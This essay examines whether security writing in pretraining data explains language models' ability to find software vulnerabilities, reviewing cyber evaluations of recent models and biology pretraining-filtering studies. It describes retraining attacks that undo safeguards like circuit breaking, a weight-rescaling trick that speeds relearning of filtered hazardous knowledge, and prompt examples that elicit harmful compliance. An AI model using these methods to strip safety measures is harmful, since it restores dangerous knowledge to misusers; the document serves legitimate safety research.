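# Testing whether security text in pretraining drives bug finding by language models

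## The question, and why comparing existing models cannot answer it

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and code and use them to produce new text and code. Since about 2025 they have been able to find security flaws in widely used software, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. People disagree about where this ability comes from. Models may have learned it from writing about security, such as public notices of flaws and accounts of how attackers used them. Or it may follow from general skill with code, so that any model good enough at programming will also notice where a program goes wrong. If the ability depends on writing about security, a developer could weaken it by leaving that writing out of training, as researchers have tried with biology. Doing so would achieve little if the ability comes from code in general.

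### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The usual teaching example is a missing bounds check. Suppose a shop's server keeps ten prices in a list, numbered 0 to 9, and looks them up with this function in the language C:

```
int price(int n) {
    return prices[n];
}
```

The function doesn't check that n is between 0 and 9, and neither does C. If n is 5000, the program typically reads whatever is stored that far along in memory and returns it as a price. If customers choose n over the internet, a stranger can read memory that the shop never meant to show. Adding one line that rejects any n below 0 or above 9 removes the flaw. If the function instead left out the sales tax, that would be an ordinary bug, meaning wrong behaviour with no known security consequence.

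Exploit development is a separate skill from bug finding. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as "taking advantage of a known vulnerability to enable unauthorized behavior". In the shop example, that would mean working out which values of n return something worth stealing. A reviewer can spot the missing line without knowing how to exploit it, and an exploit writer can work from someone else's bug report.

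Real flaws can closely resemble the textbook one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old example, since patched, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports back which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but never checked the start. This omission was usually harmless. But a start value about 2³¹ away from the real one overflowed the 32-bit arithmetic that OpenBSD used to compare positions, so the same number was treated as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Finding the flaw required noticing the missing check and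 then seeing that overflow could satisfy a condition that looks impossible.

### Where security text enters training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens (words, parts of words and fragments of code) and learns to predict each from those before it. In the last part of pretraining, called annealing or midtraining, developers switch to selected data and steadily lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Everything after pretraining is called post-training: instruction tuning on sample requests and replies, preference training on judgements of which reply is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can also do continued pretraining, in which they train an existing model to predict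 text again, using new material.

Security text is any writing that names or explains vulnerabilities. It includes advisories (notices that a product has a flaw), exploit writeups, and commits (recorded changes to code) labeled as security fixes. Such text can enter the training data at every stage. Web crawls pick up advisories, researchers' blogs and textbook chapters, while collections of public code bring in the commits. Annealing data may contain a larger share of security text than the raw web if developers select for technical writing, though they seldom publish the proportions. Post-training can include security exercises. A commit repairing the shop's price function would contain both of the things in dispute. The code change would show that lists have ends, and a message such as "fix out-of-bounds read" would tie the change to a known kind of vulnerability.

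### How well current models find flaws

For its searches, the Anthropic team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, let Mythos Preview read and run the code, and essentially asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model started from different files, beginning with those most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the crash described above.

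Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap was much larger for writing exploits than for causing crashes. On roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next, while Mythos Preview caused 595 across those two grades, more than twice as many. On turning known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

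Epoch AI, an outside group, reached a similar view. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them measuring exploits, into one index, and Mythos Preview stood about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). For discovery, models had already nearly maxed out every source-code benchmark it could find, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Counts of serious ones from 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after the model reached selected partners. But those partners also received up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found the same flaws for the same money. The heavily audited curl library is a harder test, since its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it beforehand. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there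 and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the newer model's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Explaining the jump in spring 2026 would therefore not settle where the ability to find bugs comes from, since that is partly a question about older models too.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had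 no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. The results also don't measure bug finding separately, because these tasks require finding a weakness and then exploiting it, and one score covers both.

Newer models have gone further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, produced with the model's maker, OpenAI, covers 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, though neither solved any in the hardest class. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability and others require exploiting a known one, so this score mixes the two skills too. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously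 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built exploits for 948, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 exploits on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The Linux run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. These are the company's own figures, but Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, which is fairly strong evidence that they were real.

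### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, said the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The statement deserves some weight because Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows what it trained the model on. It is good evidence of what the developers intended.

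The statement is much weaker evidence about what the model learned from. A company can refrain from training for exploits and still pretrain on every public security advisory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It does not give the share of code or security text. The "general improvements in code" could also come partly from training on security commits. Showing that security text was unnecessary would require a comparison with a model trained without it, and the statement includes no such comparison.

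The team used zero-days, flaws nobody had previously reported, so the model cannot have memorised the OpenBSD crash from an advisory. It could still have learned from thousands of other advisories that missing range checks and integer overflow are dangerous together. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the model on a level with elite security researchers but said that it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. That is consistent with a model applying what security writers had already catalogued, but also with one reasoning from the code alone, since the known classes presumably cover most flaws.

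Other circumstantial evidence favours the general account but does not settle it. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reported finding a Linux kernel vulnerability with OpenAI's model o3 and no extra tools. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Heelan credited a leap in the model's ability to reason about code. But he was judging from the model's output, which might look the same if the model had learned the skill from advisories.

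Security and programming skill have also improved at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks leading models complete reliably had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. The figure for software engineering tasks, measured by the research non-profit METR, was 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if security skill were a by-product of programming skill, but also if both grew with computing power and with training sets that took in more code and more security text together.

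### Why released models make a poor comparison

Another approach would be to line up many released models and see whether those with more security text find more flaws. A little algebra shows the trouble. Suppose, as a simplification, that each ingredient adds to a model's score in proportion to its amount. The difference in score between two models is then

ΔS = a·ΔN + b·ΔC + s·ΔT + p·ΔP + noise

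where N is the size of the model, C the amount of code in its training data, T the amount of security text and P the post-training. The question is how large s is, compared with b. An outsider can measure ΔS. For most leading models, everything else on the right-hand side is a trade secret. Downloadable models help less than one might hope. AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, comparable on its security tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, but access to a model's internal numbers does not reveal what text produced them.

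Comparing more models does not solve the problem, because the quantities involved rise together. A company that collects more public code also collects more security commits, and tends to train a larger model and spend more on post-training. Even if every quantity were disclosed, b and s would be nearly impossible to separate using a handful of models in which C and T rise in step. The real relationship is surely also more complicated than a sum, since a larger model may learn more from the same advisory.

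Comparisons between existing models can easily mislead, as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu shows. It reportedly beats Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, but does worse on other security and coding tests (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Security text in pretraining could explain this pattern, but so could post-training on tasks similar to CyberGym's. CyberGym also measures something much easier than discovery, because the model is given a description of each flaw and only has to produce an input that triggers it. Epoch AI suspects that leading models have essentially exhausted the benchmark.

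Scores can also vary a lot within a single model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved at a different point in training). It finished the simulated 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint, and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so Mythos Preview either ties with it or doubles its score, depending on the checkpoint. Ten attempts is a small sample, but nobody could isolate the effect of a few advisories from scores that vary this much for other reasons.

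Giving every model the same tools and code removes only some of the differences between them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Of 121 distinct potential issues, all three models found just one, and 100 were found by only one model. Different training data might explain the small overlap, but so might chance, since a model that searches a large codebase twice may look in different places each time. To attribute the result to training data, one would first have to know how much two runs of the same model overlap.

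GPT-6 Cyber and Astra come closest to a matched pair, because GPT-6 Cyber is a further-trained version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, in contrast to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. It recovered 40.3% of the flaws in a web-testing benchmark, against 32% for Astra. Part of any such gap can come from refusals rather than ability. On another test, ETV Bharat reports, Astra with its safeguards refused every task. For the previous generation, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) gives completion rates of 95% for the security version and 1.5% for the standard one on requests for exploit chains and similar work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra attempted, so refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. Even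 so, comparing the two can only show the effect of the added training, because both models share Astra's pretraining and whatever security text it included.

### What an ablation adds

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient, holds the rest fixed and measures what changes. Here a researcher would pretrain at least two models of the same size, with the same training procedure and the same post-training, if any. The researcher would train one on the full data and another on the same data without the security text. Each training condition is an arm of the experiment. In the equation above, ΔN and ΔP would then be zero and ΔC close to zero, so ΔS would be approximately the effect of the security text plus noise. Training each arm several times from different random starting points would give an estimate of the noise.

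Security commits are themselves code, so cutting them to close to zero removes some programming examples along with the security labels. The researcher therefore has to test ordinary programming as well as bug finding in every arm, and replace the removed text with other text so that all arms train on the same number of tokens. The experiment then measures how much more security text improves bug finding than its replacement does, so the result depends partly on which replacement is chosen.

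Such an experiment requires control over pretraining. Outsiders do not have that control for the leading models and can afford it only for much smaller ones. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment for security text. The nearest precedents come from biology, where researchers have filtered hazardous material out of pretraining data and tested how much knowledge of it remained in the resulting models.

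## What the biology filtering experiments did and found

Several AI developers worry that a language model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the filtering experiment with the fullest public record. The team, from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, AISI and the University of Oxford, pretrained several models, some on ordinary data and some on data without text close to bioweapons research, and compared their knowledge. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of further training will usually undo a safeguard added after pretraining. The team wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the material would withstand more retraining.

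### How the filter worked

The filter started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts collected for WMDP, a benchmark described below. The papers, on subjects such as dual-use virology, are fairly harmless in themselves but close to knowledge a bioweapons maker would need. "Hazardous" here means text of this kind.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 of the papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked the list again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the hazardous and general biology papers were in the hazardous ones. This left 6,178 terms, ranging from specific ones such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to broad ones such as "bioinformatics".

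The keyword list flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. To keep some of the harmless documents it had flagged, the team trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier was based on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team also had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. The team included WMDP's own collection of documents on hacking as examples of text to keep, so the classifier was trained to let security text through.

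The strong filter used the keyword list alone and dropped every suspect document throughout training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it passed suspect documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier also flagged, 4.96% of the total. The team set the classifier's threshold cautiously, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score was enough for removal. With a threshold of 0.5 and the classifier in use throughout, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

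Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, of which 500 billion were web text and 50 billion were an annealing mixture of web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction examples. The researchers put more scientific text in the annealing mixture than is usual so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on biology for any drop caused by filtering to show. They trained only until that model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A run took about five days on 128 high-end processors. The computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000, and filtering added less than 1% to each run's computation.

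The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their remaining data to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. The team also replaced removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. If the team had used sports news instead, the filtered models would have trained on less science in general, and that would have caused some of the damage on biology questions.

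### Scores on WMDP and on general tests

WMDP is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing gets 25%. The biology part has 1,273 questions on topics such as virus genetics, laboratory methods and the history of bioterrorism. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge closely related to dangerous information without including that information. The questions test whether a model knows facts, not whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

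The questions are also easier than they look. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answers. The team therefore made two harder versions of the test. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answers alone, leaving 868. For the other, they presented each option separately as a continuation of the question, and counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions, since some options, such as "Both A and C", make no sense alone.

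| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions dropped | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
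| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing earns 25% on WMDP, so results are given here as points above that. With the guessable questions dropped from the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model had a margin of 18.2 points. The strong filter left 9.7 points and the weak filter 8.9, so each removed roughly half of the margin. When answers were scored separately, the unfiltered model's margin was 11.3 points, of which the weak filter left 1.8 and the strong filter left none. "Near chance" is therefore a fair description of the filtered models only when answers are scored separately. The margin that remains in the multiple-choice version could reflect real knowledge. It could also come from leftover shortcuts, because the team dropped only the questions that all three models had guessed.

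Filtering might also have removed exam-style text, which could make the models worse at multiple-choice questions on any subject. To check, the team further trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap of nearly ten points between them barely changed. An experiment on bug finding would need a similar control.

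Most scores on the general tests moved by less than two points. The exception is LAMBADA, on which the weak-filter model gained seven points, but that test looks unstable, since the paper reports 47.1% for the unfiltered model in one place and 51.9% in another. MMLU includes a few biology subjects, which may account for part of the strong filter's loss there. The team also appears to have trained only one model per condition, so the variation between identical runs is unknown. Differences of a point or two on the general tests could easily be noise, but a ten-point loss on WMDP, repeated across four combinations of filters, is very unlikely to be.

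### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The filtered models could still use hazardous biology information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. They then asked the questions with and without the abstract. With it, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and draw the answer from it, so a model with a search engine could presumably get many of the facts back.

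The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained a model on hazardous papers and gave it the abstract.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

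A model may do badly on a test because it never learned the material, or because later training suppressed what it had learned. Retraining on the missing material helps to tell these apart, since suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly. O'Brien and colleagues ran this retraining attack four times on each model. Each run went through the hazardous papers twice, about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. Two of the runs adjusted every parameter, and the other two trained a small add-on, which takes less compute.

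The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking alone failed much sooner. Retraining on Wikipedia text with no hazardous biology undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores, which is good evidence that those models lacked the knowledge. Filtering's value as a defence is more modest, since the researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run several thousand. They put more weight on the difficulty of collecting good data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

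In October 2026 another group challenged this result using the same models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed how fast the models relearned without changing the models' outputs beforehand. Their method relies on how attention works in language models. The model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and multiplies queries by keys to determine which tokens matter to each other. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged.

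Training, however, adjusts the two sets of weights separately. Suppose a query is 2, a key is 3, and a training step should raise their product of 6. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each number in proportion to the other. At a learning rate of 0.01, the query rises to 2.03 and the key to 3.02, which makes the product 6.13. Rescaling by a factor of 8 changes the query to 16 and the key to 0.375 but leaves the product at 6. The same training step then moves them to about 16.004 and 0.535, which raises the product to 8.56. In general, rescaling by a factor α divides the effective step on the query weights by α² and multiplies the effective step on the key weights by α².

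Rosati and colleagues then retrained the unfiltered and strong-filter models on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, in 293 steps, and tested them on 100 others. They did this three times for each model, with the questions in a different order each time.

| Model and scaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
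| Unfiltered, no rescaling | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter, no rescaling | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the other questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it the slowest of all. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in the original study is an artifact of how the weights were scaled.

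That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. They didn't test the unfiltered model at α = 8, which might have sped it up too and restored the gap. An attacker would use the fastest version of each model, as Rosati and colleagues themselves point out, so those are the versions to compare. The remaining difference between 54% and 60% is six questions out of 100, too few to show whether a gap remains. The attack is also very different from the original one. The models trained on exam questions for 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used papers for 10,000. The exam still contained the guessable questions, so a model could gain a good deal by learning that the longest answer is often right. The α² arithmetic holds exactly only for plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

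A narrower point still holds, and it matters for any experiment that adds removed text back. How fast a model relearns depends partly on factors unrelated to what it knew. Rosati and colleagues give a tiny example. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model's answer is a·x, with a starting at 0. The model always answers 0, which gives no information about the correct answer. A single gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1, and the model then answers perfectly. It started with no knowledge of the task but already had the one feature the task required.

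Something similar happened in a real but very small network. A pretrained BERT model with no prior training on the task learned to separate world news from business news in about 75 steps. The same network starting from random weights had not learned to do so after 1,000 steps. General pretraining had evidently taught the model most of what it needed, although the experiment did not exclude news from the pretraining data.

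Rescaling leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so it does not affect the WMDP scores measured before any retraining. For an ablation, the difference in those scores between filtered and unfiltered models is the main result. Relearning speed is supporting evidence that now needs more careful interpretation.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic also tried filtering at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), they reported removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the full data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They describe the models as medium-sized but do not give a number for their size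 or for the share of text removed.

The headline result is a 33% reduction on a test of harmful knowledge, again made of WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. The 33% comes from measuring both scores from the 25% that guessing would earn:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The filter removed a third of the margin above chance, or 2.9 questions in every hundred. Subtracting chance is right because no filter can remove lucky guesses, but dividing by a number as small as 8.7 magnifies any error. If the uncertainties are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The effect is almost certainly real, but its size is only roughly known. Chen and colleagues also tried a range of filter thresholds and took the headline figure from one of them, which may make it slightly too high.

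By the same calculation on the full set of WMDP biology questions, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 46% of the margin above chance and the weak filter removed 42%. The two studies' results are therefore closer than "near chance" and "2.9 points" suggest. The studies differ more in their unfiltered models. Anthropic's scored only 8.7 points above chance, compared with 27.8 for the other group's, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. An experiment on bug finding would have the same problem if its unfiltered model could barely find bugs.

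At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in performance on ordinary prose, computer code, general knowledge, mathematics, or school and college questions in biology and chemistry, though the mathematics results fluctuated between thresholds. They expected an overly aggressive filter to lower scores on the ordinary chemistry and biology questions first, because those subjects are closest to the material being removed. In a security experiment, the closest subject would be ordinary programming.

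Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's score on a labelled test set did not predict how the filter would affect a trained model, which they learned only by pretraining models on the filtered data. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones, and scored six kinds of classifier on those. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. A small model trained on labelled examples came close behind (0.94 against 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms). The large model was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the researchers tried using it to check what the small model had flagged. Models pretrained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the harmful questions than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents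 differ too much from the generated ones.

### What slips past a filter

Any filter misses some text, and a little missed text can have a large effect on what a model learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) first studied this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by trying to filter the Spanish out of children's stories in English and Spanish, using models of up to 64 million parameters. When even a small share of the Spanish text escaped the filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly.

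Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the unwanted text in training but confines what the model learns from it. The researchers set aside a small part of each layer of the network. Text labelled as unwanted can change only that part. On some of the text labelled as safe, the model runs with the part switched off, so that it learns to manage without it. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. At the end the researchers set the reserved part to zero. Unwanted text that nobody had labelled turned out to change mostly the reserved part as well, probably because the relevant knowledge was already there. In one run, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the final model only as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary one. (Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents is another response to the problem.)

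In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues reported a test on biology. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, which held 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The models were too small for WMDP, so the team measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

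Masking raised the loss on biology more than either filter did at the same loss on other subjects. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. The masked model's loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was between those of the two filtered models, so it retained less biology than the strictly filtered model but more of these neighbouring subjects.

Two of the filtering results bear on security text. First, both filtered models ended up slightly better on general subjects than the unfiltered model. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on everything other than biology. A filtered model can thus gain on some tests simply because of the text that replaced what was removed, and an experimenter could mistake that gain for a benefit of the filter. Second, the weak filter made the model worse at medicine, chemistry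 and the environment, although it removed no articles with those labels. The model had been learning about these neighbouring subjects from biology articles. If models also learn about ordinary programming from security text, removing that text should make them worse at ordinary programming.

The team also retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. The weak-filter model needed 325 steps, or 85 million biology tokens. The strict-filter and masked models each needed 350 steps, or 92 million, so removing three more subject areas with the strict filter added only 25 steps. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a post-training method for removing knowledge, needed 50 steps. Here the filtered models did catch up, with less than a third of the text that O'Brien and colleagues had used in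 their attack. But these models were far smaller, and predicting Wikipedia articles is a different test from answering expert questions. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and biology's share of Wikipedia is probably much larger than the share of dangerous text in a web crawl.

### Why Anthropic did not adopt filtering

Anthropic nonetheless decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at the company, explained why in a post on X. He granted that filtering is attractive, since a model that knows little about weapons would be of little use to someone who tricked it or stole it. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Filtering even more would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the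 models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, and did not think it gave enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

This can be reconciled with Anthropic's published study. A fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is a third of the margin above chance, but it is also a relatively small effect. The published study tested whether filtering reduces knowledge with acceptable side effects, while Wei was asking whether it reduces knowledge enough to rely on. His point about tools also fits the finding that filtered models answer well when given the abstract.

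Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. He asked how much neighbouring knowledge Anthropic's filtering had removed for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks, whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He said that in his own project, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

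Wei's account is hard to weigh without answers to these questions. He has seen results that outsiders haven't, and his employer had reason to want filtering to work. But his post contains no numbers, and parts of it are predictions. The post is decent evidence that narrow filtering was not enough for Anthropic's purposes and weak evidence about what a careful broad filter would do.

O'Brien had earlier said that negative results from OpenAI were hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his group and from Anthropic. He may have meant OpenAI's safety report on its open-weight gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, the same month as both studies. If so, the result is hard to compare with theirs and can't replace a test on a pair of matched models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the report describes extensive retraining attacks without giving the number of examples or steps. They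 also list OpenAI among several developers that mention filtering their pretraining data without saying what they removed or how they judged the result.

Filtering has also failed on a different target. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models of 1.7 billion parameters from another group, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. Retraining the filtered model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder, and getting it to comply by putting examples of compliance in the prompt was considerably easier. The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but fails against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help, that a model can learn from almost any text. They offer this as speculation, and the two models are small, but it is a reason not to assume that the biology results apply to software, since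 a model may be able to learn to find bugs from almost any code. O'Brien has said he would like to know whether offensive security knowledge can be filtered out without harming ordinary software engineering. He thought this might well be difficult, though he had once thought the same about biology.

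## Four explanations of bug finding and what each predicts

The answer to O'Brien's question about filtering security knowledge depends on how models become able to find flaws. Four plausible explanations make different predictions about a model that never read security text, but those predictions overlap, which makes the explanations harder to tell apart by experiment.

### Security text teaches the patterns

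According to the security-text explanation, models learn what flaws look like from what people have written about them. Code alone helps little because it usually contains no sign of its mistakes. The shop's price function, for example, works for honest customers, so nothing around it suggests a problem. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next, and the next line in that function is `return prices[n]` whether or not the programmer should have checked `n` first.

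An advisory identifies the faulty line among thousands of harmless ones, names the mistake and explains what an attacker could do with it. A security commit shows the same function before and after the repair, much like a worked example. Such text is also plentiful. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training data from the security company Trend Micro, includes 559,054 vulnerability records. A model trained on that many could recognise a flaw by its resemblance to earlier ones.

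### Skill with code is enough

On the code account, a vulnerability is a fact about what a program does, and a model that can follow the program can find it. A model needs only ordinary programming knowledge to see that the price function can read past the end of its list. Textbooks include warnings about such reads because they make programs crash, and programmers have posted many questions about these crashes on forums.

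Training on code also gives a model constant practice at tracing what code does. To predict the expected result in a test file, the model has to work out what the tested function returns. Finding the OpenBSD crash required the same skill, applied to some 32-bit arithmetic and careful tracking of a list with one entry. The model only needs to consider an attacker as well, and a prompt can prompt that in one sentence by mentioning that strangers choose n. Anthropic's own explanation of Mythos Preview is closest to this account.

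### Code gives the skill, security text the names

On the mixed account, code teaches a model to trace what a program does, while security text teaches it the names of flaws and the habit of looking for them. A programmer who could trace a flaw may never think to look for it. Most C programmers could say what happens when n is 5000, yet programmers keep writing functions like this one because they are thinking about prices at the time.

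The name of a bug can work as a set of instructions. "Use-after-free" means that a program uses memory it has already released. To look for one, a reviewer lists every place where the program releases memory and checks whether anything uses that memory later. A model that had never seen the term might be capable of each step but not take them when a user asks for vulnerabilities. If so, a filtered model would do badly when asked to find a use-after-free, but would do nearly as well as an unfiltered one when asked whether the program ever uses memory after releasing it.

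### Post-training and tools do most of the work

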